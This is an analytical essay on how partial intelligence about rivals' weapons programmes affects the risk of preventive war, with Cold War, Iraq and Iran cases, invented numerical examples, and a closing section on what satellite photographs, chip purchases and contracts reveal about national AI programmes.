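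The Soviet Perimeter command system, which entered service in 1985, addressed the danger that an attack on Moscow would kill the few people who could order a launch and leave the missiles in their silos. According to Soviet officers who worked on it, the leadership could activate the system in a crisis by giving permission in advance. If a small crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leadership, and sensors reported nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the crew could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below. A General Secretary with eight minutes to decide could therefore activate Perimeter and wait, rather than launch on an unconfirmed warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

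An American analyst who detected only parts of Perimeter might have seen a rocket carrying a transmitter, a new bunker and a change in who could order a launch. A state planning to strike first would want all of these too, so that its remaining missiles could still fly if retaliation killed its leaders. Activating Perimeter in a crisis would have looked even worse, although its purpose was to let the leaders hold their fire. Outsiders learned how it worked only in the 1990s. The Soviet government's secrecy also removed much of the system's value as a deterrent, because an enemy hoping to win a war by destroying Moscow would not have known that the missiles might launch anyway.

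The most troublesome way to harden forces is to make them respond faster. Aircraft that can take off within 30 minutes are harder to catch on the ground than aircraft in maintenance, but they are also much better placed to attack. Concrete shelters would protect the aircraft without reducing a rival's warning of an attack.

### Attacking before the rival grows stronger

The strike threshold above applies to preemptive attacks. Fearon traces the temptation to attack preventively to a *commitment problem*, in which a rising state cannot commit to not using the power it will have later.

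An invented example shows how this can lead to war. Two states dispute oil revenue of 100 a year for ten years. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year. A war costs each side 100, and the winner takes all the remaining revenue. Fighting now is therefore worth 600 to the declining state (70 per cent of 1,000, minus 100). If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. From next year, the rising state need only offer it what it could expect from fighting then, a total of 170 (30 per cent of 900, minus 100). Peace is worth at most 270, so the declining state attacks.

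Yet a steady payment of 65 a year would give the declining state 650 and leave the rising state 350, which is more than the 200 the rising state can expect from a war now. Both would accept that deal if someone could enforce it, but nobody can, and next year the rising state would be strong enough to demand new terms.

Neither side in this example has misread the other, and better intelligence would not help. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, rather than a future attack. The rising state might avert the war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have relied on that promise once Russia was stronger. This made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon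 does not think it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

Real governments also have to guess how fast a rival is rising and what it will do with its strength. A worst-case reading can therefore lead to a preventive war even when nobody expects an attack soon.

### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research, and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had access to it. Menachem Begin's government believed that Iraq would use it to make bombs, and wanted to strike before the reactor started because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it later pursued a larger,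 secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. According to The Straits Times' *What we know about Iran’s nuclear programme*, the IAEA had said the day before the Israeli attack that it could not determine whether the programme was exclusively peaceful. Inspectors had counted 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran said, as it always has, that it did not want a bomb.

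On 28 February 2026, while the United States was still negotiating with Iran, the two allies attacked again. The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* quotes President Donald Trump as saying the aim was "eliminating imminent threats". His envoy had claimed Iran was probably a week away from having bomb-making material, a claim independent experts rejected. The word "imminent" implies preemption, but the nuclear argument was preventive, because even a country a week away from having the material would still have had to build a weapon and decide to use it.

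The strikes destroyed Iran's main centrifuge facilities and its only uranium conversion plant, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*. It also reports that much of the enriched uranium is probably buried at Isfahan, where Iran could still retrieve it, though American intelligence agencies are confident they would notice. A satellite study by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, found no renewed enrichment, according to Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026). But one of the targets in 2026 was a previously unknown complex east of Tehran where the institute suspects Iran was working on the metal core of a weapon. If the institute is right, the suspicion that Iran was hiding weapons work had some basis.

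The attacks also made it harder to know what Iran was doing. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material since June* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA still had no access to the declared nuclear material and no information about it. Iran said inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat. Anyone deciding whether to strike again has a worse estimate of Iran's activities than in June 2025.

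Iran has meanwhile hardened what is left of its nuclear programme. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* cites an assessment that Iran was sealing tunnels at Isfahan, speeding up work on deep underground facilities near Natanz and moving centrifuges to better-protected sites. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the programme's head, said in November that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats. That is plausible, but such sites could also protect weapons work. Hindustan Times also reports that hardliners were calling more openly for a bomb.

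A ceasefire in April 2026 did not end the conflict. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* put the death toll at 8,000 or more by November. In early December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, the US navy was blockading Iranian ports, Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense". The attack on Osirak had taken one afternoon and led to no wider war, so a government that used it to predict the consequences of attacking Iran would have greatly underestimated them.

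### Why preemptive wars are so rare

Few wars have begun with a preemptive attack, which suggests that reciprocal fear is not a common cause of war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if the attacker fought mainly because it believed it would itself be attacked in the short term. Only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The First World War is a debatable case because, as Fearon points out, the advantage of striking first became a concern only late in the crisis of July 1914, and leaders weighed it against the political drawbacks of attacking.

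The 1967 war is a clearer case. In May the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt moved its army into Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, which it could not keep mobilized for long. On 5 June its aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Historians still argue about whether the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, meant to attack. Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser meant to. But Egypt's aircraft were so exposed, and the gain from striking first so large, that a moderate probability of an Egyptian attack could have been enough for Israel to strike.

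*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon's time were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. This is much higher than Reiter's figure but doesn't contradict it, because it includes preventive wars. The two studies use different lists of wars, so the gap between their figures proves little, but it fits Fearon's view that preventive motives have mattered more than preemptive ones.

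Reiter's finding is good evidence that fear of imminent attack seldom starts wars, but weaker evidence that governments seldom have that fear, because he counted only wars. A government that expected an attack, waited and turned out to be wrong would not appear in his list. Preemptive wars could be rare because false alarms are rare, or because false alarms are common but governments are very reluctant to strike first.

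Israel's decision in 1973 shows how high a threshold can be. On the morning of 6 October its leaders expected an attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to bomb Syria first, but the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, largely because she feared the United States would be slower to help a country that had fired the first shot. In the formula, the political damage from looking like the aggressor reduced B. If that damage exceeds the military gain, B is negative and striking first is not justified even if an attack is certain. Reiter thought such political damage helped explain why preemptive wars are so rare.

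If preemptive wars are rare because thresholds are high, a weapon that could disarm a rival in a single strike would raise B and lower the threshold, making the historical record a poor guide. Most of the wars Reiter counted took place before any state had missiles that could reach an enemy's command bunkers within minutes.

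## Whether half-hidden preparations are more dangerous than hidden or visible ones

A government watching a rival may not know whether a military programme exists, what its purpose is, how large it is or what stage it has reached. Perroots, for instance, knew there was a Soviet alert but did not know its purpose or scale.

These gaps lead to different mistakes. Before Israel bombed Osirak, everyone knew how big the reactor was and that it had not started, but no inspector could establish what Saddam Hussein meant to do with it. A government that does not know the scale of a rival's arsenal cannot tell how many weapons it needs, and may build far too many. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) points out that a state which has completed only some of the steps towards a powerful weapon may be open to attack, while one that has completed them all may be fairly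 safe. A rival that does not know which stage the state has reached may think it must attack now or lose its chance.

Learning more about a programme can also make a rival more afraid, even when learning everything would reassure it. A satellite photograph may show the size of a factory but not what it makes. If the analysts already suspect missiles, a bigger factory will worry them more, though they would stop worrying if they found out that it made tractors.

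### When hiding counts as evidence

Suppose a satellite photographs workers putting up a roof over a patch of desert before they start to dig. The analysts learn that someone is building something and wants to hide it. How much the roof should alarm them depends on a likelihood ratio. If analysts notice concealment at 80 per cent of dangerous weapons sites and 20 per cent of harmless sites, noticing the roof multiplies the odds of a weapon by four. If that country's army puts roofs over all its building sites, including harmless ones, the roof is almost worthless as evidence.

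States hide harmless things for reasons such as commercial secrecy, embarrassment about poor workmanship, or habit. The Soviet Union hid Perimeter, a system meant to let its leaders hold off on a nuclear launch. Analysts who have never seen states hide things for harmless reasons will tend to overestimate how strongly concealment suggests hostile intent.

As with the lit windows, the absence of a sign is also evidence, so a search that finds no concealment should lower the estimate a little. If an analyst treats a roof as proof of guilt and the absence of a roof as proof of very good concealment, neither observation can change the analyst's mind.

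Secrecy can sometimes suggest weakness rather than strength, depending on what the hider fears. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a small state that may or may not have acquired advanced weapons, and a big power that may attack it. In one equilibrium of their model (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), the small state lets inspectors in if it has weapons, because the weapons deter attack, and refuses if it has none. The big power can therefore infer from a refusal that the small state is unarmed.

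### One programme in ten

This example uses invented numbers to compare hidden, half-hidden and visible preparations. A rival knows that a state has some advanced military programme. One such programme in ten would give its owner a decisive advantage, and the other nine are innocent. The rival attacks if it puts the chance that the programme is decisive above 25 per cent. This strike threshold is like the one derived earlier from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, except that it applies to a preventive attack.

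If programmes are fully hidden, the rival knows only that one in ten is decisive. Ten per cent is below its threshold, so it never attacks, and the decisive programmes are completed. If programmes are fully visible, it attacks only the decisive ones, which are 10 in every 100.

Now suppose programmes are half-hidden, and the rival detects concealment in 80 per cent of decisive programmes and 20 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 100 programmes, that is 8 decisive ones and 18 innocent ones. The rival cannot tell these 26 apart, so it estimates the chance that each is decisive at 8 in 26, or 31 per cent. It attacks all of them, and more than two-thirds of its attacks hit innocent programmes. In the 74 cases where it detects nothing, its estimate falls to under 3 per cent and it does not attack.

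So far the example supports the claim that a partial view is the most dangerous. But the result changes with the threshold. The table gives the number of attacks per 100 programmes, with attacks on innocent programmes in brackets:

| Strike threshold | Fully hidden | Half-hidden | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 (90) | 26 (18) | 10 (0) |
| 25% | 0 (0) | 26 (18) | 10 (0) |
| 35% | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 10 (0) |

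No ranking holds for every rival, because the danger depends on the threshold at which the rival attacks. At a threshold of 5 per cent, full secrecy is by far the worst, because the rival's starting estimate of 10 per cent is already enough to make it attack. A partial view helps by letting it rule out 74 programmes. At 35 per cent, detecting concealment does not alarm the rival enough to make it attack, so half-hidden programmes are as safe as hidden ones and only visible decisive programmes are in danger. Half-hidden programmes attract the most attacks only if the threshold is between 10 and 31 per cent.

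The quality of the intelligence matters too. If innocent builders were caught hiding things 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, the estimate after detection would be only 18 per cent, and a rival with a threshold of 25 per cent would not attack. If intelligence detected 95 per cent of decisive cases and only 5 per cent of innocent ones, the estimate would be 68 per cent. Even rivals with much higher thresholds would then attack, but they would make only 14 attacks per 100 programmes, about a third of them by mistake.

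The example allows the rival only to attack or wait, but it could also race, harden its forces or ask for an explanation. The fully hidden column assumes that the rival is sure some programme exists. If it thought there was only a 40 per cent chance, its estimate would be 4 per cent, and even the most nervous rival in the table would hold back. The rival would also have trouble bombing a site it had never found. Counting attacks also leaves out the harm a decisive programme could do if completed, which is what the rival feared.

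The biggest omission is that a state may never start a decisive programme if it knows its rival is watching. The share of programmes that are decisive is instead held at one in ten, regardless of what the rival can see.

### When states choose what to build

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) note that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose. Earlier theories had mostly attributed these shifts to economic growth, which no government can stop at will. Debs and Monteiro find that if a rival can perfectly observe the decision to invest, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investment. If investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

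In the example, this would remove every attack from the visible column. Nobody would start a decisive programme that was certain to provoke an attack, so the rival would have nothing to attack at any of the three thresholds.

A simplified game shows why mistakes under secrecy can be so frequent. Suppose the rival sees nothing and has a threshold of 25 per cent. If fewer than a quarter of states armed, it would never attack, so every state would want to arm. If more than a quarter armed, it would always attack, and arming would be a waste of money. The only stable outcome is for a quarter to arm and the rival to attack some of the time. Three out of four of its attacks then hit states that did not arm. If attacking became easier and the threshold fell to 5 per cent, only one state in twenty would arm, but nineteen out of twenty attacks would be mistakes.

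For the peaceful half of the result to hold, the rival must find out about the preparations in time, and its threat to attack must be believable. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Americans could see much of what was happening, but attacking would have been very dangerous because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, so the threat of an attack did little to deter North Korea.

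Debs and Monteiro explain why a state might hide a programme that would provoke an attack. Meirowitz and Sartori (2006), in *Secrecy and War*, find a reason for secrecy even between states that start with no secrets. In their model, two states buy arms, then bargain, and fight if the bargaining fails. The result of the fight depends on both arsenals. Each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

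Suppose that both arsenals were perfectly predictable. The two states would strike a bargain that reflected their strength instead of fighting. But then one of them could secretly buy fewer weapons, save the money and still get the terms its expected arsenal had earned. The other would come to expect this and would sometimes call the bluff. Both states therefore have a reason to be unpredictable.

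In this model, each state knows that the other is arming and why, and is uncertain only about the scale. War in the model does not require a worst-case reading, since a state may fight because it underestimates its rival's strength.

### When doubt protects

Baliga and Sjöström go further and find that ambiguity can make both sides better off. They argue against the view that inspections always promote peace. In their model, a small state can pay to develop advanced weapons, but the effort may fail. The big power may be a dove, which does not want to attack, a hawk, which attacks whatever it finds, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it expects little resistance. Inspections are cheap and never wrong, but the big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed state alone. An inspector's report that the small state has no advanced weapons may therefore lead to an invasion.

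In an invented example, the small state loses 100 if it is attacked while unarmed and 50 if it is attacked while armed. With inspections, the chance of attack is 40 per cent if the state is unarmed and 5 per cent if it is armed. Arming therefore reduces its expected loss from 40 to 2.5, a gain of 37.5. Without inspections, the chance of attack is 24 per cent either way, because the big power cannot tell the difference. Arming then reduces only the damage from an attack, not the chance of one, so the gain is 24 per cent of 50, or 12. If weapons cost 12, every small state would buy them under inspections. Without inspections, states would be indifferent, and only some of them would need to arm to leave the big power uncertain.

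In the model, even a state that has succeeded in arming keeps quiet about it, because there is a small chance that its leader is the sort who would give weapons to terrorists. Revealing the weapons would make him look like that sort and could bring on the attack. Baliga and Sjöström cite a North Korean vice-minister who told visiting American scientists that a report confirming his country's weapons might cause the United States to act.

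Fewer weapons do not necessarily mean fewer wars, though. With these numbers, inspections lead every small state to arm, and the chance of attack is 5 per cent, compared with 24 per cent under ambiguity. If weapons programmes cost half as much and half of them failed, inspections would expose the failures, and the chance of attack would be about 22 per cent, almost the same as without inspections. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that some opportunists attack a state that turns out to be armed, and that these mistakes can make ambiguity bad for the small state even when it is good for the big power.

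The benefits of ambiguity also depend on the cost of arming. If weapons are expensive enough, the small state will not build them even under inspections, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are cheap, the small state will probably build them anyway, and an opportunistic big power would rather know whether it has. Every type of big power prefers ambiguity only when the cost is between these extremes.

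This differs from Debs and Monteiro's result mainly because the big power fears different things in the two models. Their rival attacks to stop a state from becoming strong, so doubt provokes it, whereas an opportunist attacks weakness and is deterred by doubt. A state may have one enemy of each kind. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models this position and derives conditions under which the state will stay ambiguous, which depend on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

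### Showing part of a secret

Governments also have a practical reason to keep some things half-hidden. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it, but certain weapons stop working once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept quiet about it for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines harder to find. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), a spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of that ability.

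Green and Long suggest that a government should reveal a capability when it has others like it and the enemy will be slow to counter it. After the Korean airliner was shot down in September 1983, the United States released its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio. The intercepts exposed a Soviet lie, and the air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) reports a similar pattern in long peacetime rivalries, where states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when it is doubtful that the adversary can counter it.

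A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked, but fed them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020) recommends this middle course in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work. Another drawback of complete secrecy, Holmes notes, is that a weapon may perform badly in war if the force using it could never practise with it under realistic conditions.

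Green and Long's findings concern what states choose to reveal, and provide little evidence about whether the rival will panic. One of their examples suggests that it might. East German intelligence sources described an American programme of the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, which was allegedly meant to interfere with the control of Soviet forces, including nuclear ones. The United States did not advertise it because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But if East Berlin learned of the programme, the secret had partly leaked, and Green and Long think the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in the mid-1980s. Such hardening would have been sensible, but a more frightened government could have concluded that the Americans wanted to cut its missiles off from their commanders before striking first.

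Statistical and formal studies give no simple answer either. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* proposes that states are on average more prudent when they are less certain how a war would go. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a formal study of shifts in power, finds that models which assume states can foresee these shifts predict too much war. But *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) finds that arms races are most likely when the stakes are prominent and uncertainty is high, as in territorial rivalries or a new leader's early years in office. These claims are compatible, because a government that does not know how a war would end has good reason both to avoid starting one and to buy more weapons in case it comes.

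### Racing: the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Americans therefore knew that the programme existed and what it was for, but not how many missiles the Soviets were building. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have about 100 missiles by 1960 and 500 in the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that a factory had produced 250 missiles in a year.

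American U-2 spy planes photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights over Soviet territory stopped when a missile shot one down in May 1960. People who believed in a large Soviet missile force could always argue that it was somewhere the planes had not photographed. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the need to close the "missile gap". In August 1960 satellites began to return photographs of much larger areas, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably below ten.

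The missile gap was a worst-case reading that lasted because the United States could see the Soviet missile programme but not its scale. Khrushchev used doubt about the size of his arsenal as a deterrent, and for a few years the bluff gave him more influence than his actual missiles justified. It also strengthened the case of Americans who wanted more missiles.

The arms race continued after the photographs ended the fear of a missile gap. Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was probably no gap, yet Kennedy sped up the missile programmes that spring. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, long after it knew how few the Soviets had started with. Jobs, campaign promises and rivalry between the armed services all played a part, so nobody can say how many of those missiles an honest Soviet count in 1958 would have prevented.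 The episode is also weak evidence about the risk of attack, because American planners did not need to know the exact number of Soviet missiles to see that Soviet bombers could destroy American cities.

Visibility could also be dangerous. In October 1961 the United States announced that it was far ahead in nuclear weapons, which exposed Soviet weakness. Many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev decided the following spring to send missiles to Cuba.

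### Near-attack: Cuba in 1962

Khrushchev planned to keep the missiles secret until they were in place and announce them in November. This was close to the temptation that Debs and Monteiro describe, since attacking finished missiles would be much riskier than attacking a building site. Cuban leaders suggested a public defence agreement instead, but he refused.

American intelligence at first made a best-case reading of the Soviet build-up in Cuba. It saw ships, troops and anti-aircraft missiles arriving, but judged on 19 September that the Soviets were unlikely to put missiles there that could strike the United States. A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October. When Kennedy met his advisers two days later, most of them assumed he would bomb the sites. The discovery left the Americans short of time because they did not know exactly when the missiles would be ready to fire.

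The incomplete photographs also made American officials more cautious. The air force could not promise to find and destroy every missile, and one surviving missile might have hit a city. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to withdraw the missiles. If the photographs had been complete, an air strike might have looked easier.

The Americans still underestimated the Soviet forces in Cuba. They thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops, when there were over 40,000, and they did not know that the Soviets had brought close to a hundred warheads for short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviets could have used these weapons against American troops landing on the beaches, so in this respect the Americans were in more danger from what they had missed than from anything they had wrongly suspected.

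Cuba is only partly a case of half-hidden preparations provoking a rival. The photographs left little doubt about what kind of missiles these were, so Kennedy was not considering an attack based on ambiguous evidence. He might have objected almost as strongly to missiles that arrived under a public treaty. But if the Soviets had proposed the deployment openly, the two governments could at least have argued about it before the missiles arrived. Soviet officials had also given assurances that no such weapons were coming, which made Khrushchev's later explanations harder to believe.

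### War: Iraq in 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It hid some of them, and secretly destroyed many weapons without proper records, so it could not later prove they were gone. Inspectors caught Iraq lying so often that they stopped trusting it. They left in December 1998, shortly before an American and British bombing campaign, and did not return for almost four years.

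By October 2002 American intelligence had concluded that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Most agencies also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. The United States led an invasion in March 2003, after which investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. Friedman (2019) notes in *War and Chance* that experts had overestimated the chance that Saddam was pursuing such weapons.

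The analysts had good reason to suspect concealment, because Iraq had been caught at it before. But they took later evasions as signs of hidden weapons without asking how Saddam would behave if he had none. According to a study by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, cited by Baliga and Sjöström, Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but "flatly rejected a suggestion that the regime remove all doubts", because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. An unarmed Iraq would therefore have looked evasive too, so its evasions were weaker evidence of weapons.

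Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. An analyst who was 80 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought the inspectors would miss them 30 per cent of the time, should have lowered his estimate to 55 per cent after one clean round of inspections and to about 10 per cent after two more independent rounds. Real rounds are less independent than this, because inspectors may miss a good hiding place every time, but their continued failure to find anything was still evidence against stockpiles. An analyst who attributed it entirely to Iraqi skill at hiding would have kept his estimate at 80 per cent.

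Saddam had two audiences, as in Hummel's model. He worried about Iran, which might have attacked if Iraq were weak, and underestimated the United States, which was more worried about Iraq's strength. His ambiguity may have deterred Iran, though nobody knows whether Iran was planning to attack. It did not deter the United States, which issued its troops protective suits and invaded.

Iraq fits the mistaken attack in the worked example only if the United States would not have invaded without the uncertainty about Iraq's weapons. Overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some officials wanted him gone for reasons that had little to do with what weapons he had. If they would have invaded anyway, complete openness by Iraq would have removed their best public argument without preventing the war. It could even have made the invasion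 look easier, by confirming that Iraq had no chemical weapons to use against the troops.

### The programmes that nobody attacked

These three cases are famous because a rival reacted strongly. Others ended more quietly. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert in South Africa. Moscow told Washington, and several governments put pressure on South Africa, which closed the site but went on to build six bombs. Nobody attacked the country, and it later dismantled the bombs. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The United States suspected an illegal biological weapons programme, while the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The suspicion was correct and the programme was enormous, but no American government was going to attack a nuclear superpower over it.

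Historians would have to count quiet cases like these, along with Cuba and Iraq, to find out how often half-hidden programmes lead to war. To compare half-hidden programmes with fully secret ones, they would also have to count the programmes that no rival ever noticed, and the best hidden of those are not in any archive they can read.

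## What a rival state can see of an AI programme

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. In November 2026 the largest, at New Carlisle in Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego averages about 800. Epoch AI, a research group, works mostly from satellite photographs, permits and company statements, all of which an intelligence service can also use. A rival state can therefore establish fairly easily that the biggest AI programmes exist, but it has much more trouble working out what they are for and what stage they have reached.

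These gaps matter for *AI preparations*, which are steps by a state, or firms it backs, towards AI that a rival could believe will give a decisive military advantage. The usual fear is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. But the same buildings, chips and engineers also serve ordinary commercial customers, so almost every sign of these preparations has a harmless explanation.

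| What a rival sees | What it can establish | What stays open | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | Existence, scale, stage of construction | Purpose, and often the user | Paying customers |
| Chip purchases | Future scale | Purpose | A cloud computing service |
| Hiring | Purpose, loosely | Scale and stage | Defensive work |
| Publications falling silent | Perhaps existence | Everything else | Commercial secrecy |
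| Government contracts | Purpose, in part | Stage | Protecting government networks |
| Tighter security | That the owner has something to protect | What it is | Fear of thieves |
| Released models | Stage, as a minimum | What the company has kept back | An ordinary product |

### Buildings, power and chips

In a satellite photograph, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling equipment outside the walls or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and work out how much power the chips could be using. About four in five of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Some early estimates were less accurate. In one, Epoch's staff applied their cooling-tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that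 used a different kind of cooler, and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Photographs can also show what stage a building has reached. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch judged that it was not yet fully running. By May the fans appeared as coloured blurs, which meant they were turning, and cars were parked outside. Moving fans are a better sign than the lit ministry windows of 1983, because working chips have to be cooled.

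By August the Horinger site had a capacity of 170 megawatts, 18 per cent of the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, presumably because its Huawei chips do less computing per watt. An analyst who could count the fans but did not know which chips were inside would have overestimated the site's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

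Even an analyst who knew what chips a site held would not know what they were being used for. They could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing both at once. Sometimes the chips' owner is also unclear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site, of 221 megawatts, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

Suppose a site's power is estimated at 1,000 megawatts, give or take a factor of 1.4, or about 700 to 1,400. If anywhere from a tenth to all of that power could be training a new model, the training could be using between 70 and 1,400 megawatts, a twentyfold range. Better photographs would reduce only the uncertainty about the site's total power, which is much the smaller of the two.

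Evidence from the power supply has the same limits. To start up Colossus 2, Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. A suspicious analyst might see a private power station as hardening against attack, since it would keep the chips running if the grid went down. Epoch's researchers, quoted by TechSpot, thought the company may have done this to get regulatory approval faster.

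Chip purchases indicate how much computing power a country will have in a year or two. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if the United States exported them to China in 2026, would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But purchases do not show what the chips are for. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which criticises the idea that states could deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, gives a hypothetical example of a false alarm. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, so Washington activates its plans for sabotage, but China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

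The example is hypothetical, but a real order a year later was ambiguous in a similar way. TechNode (2026) relayed a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. Unnamed sources said DeepSeek would use the chips to run models and had no plans to train new ones on them. The company had not confirmed the plan when The Next Web published *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The reassurance depends on what a few people said about the company's intentions, and a company can often train models on chips it bought for something else.

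A surge in construction is also weak evidence of a secret programme, because construction is surging anyway. By Epoch's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An analyst should expect a new record this year whether or not anyone is seeking global dominance, so a record's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The signs also appear together, because one decision to build a data centre produces a construction site, a power contract, a chip order and a burst of hiring. Counting these as four warnings would repeat the mistake of the officer who counted one exercise three times.

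### People, papers and guards

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this silence meant they were working on a bomb, and he was right. Fission had no civilian market at the time, so it was hard to think of a harmless reason for all of them to stop at once.

AI companies have an obvious commercial reason for secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, citing competition as well as safety. A company that stops publishing may have found something of military value, but it may just as well have found something its competitors would copy. Similarly, a laboratory that recruits experts in breaking into computers could be planning attacks or testing its own defences.

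A government contract can reveal more about purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO's communications agency has used the company's cybersecurity models to process up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. OpenAI also supported a 2026 exercise, Crossed Swords, in which participants built AI agents (models that can take actions by themselves, such as browsing websites or running programs) for cyber operations. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step both to repairing it and to exploiting it, so a Russian analyst need not accept OpenAI's description of its users as defenders.

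Some of the evidence is reassuring. The EU's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and fixes for all four are public. A state that wanted to exploit those flaws would have kept them secret. A state could still publish some flaws and keep others secret, but published fixes belong on a watcher's list of signs as evidence against an attack. The Cold War lists had almost no signs of that kind.

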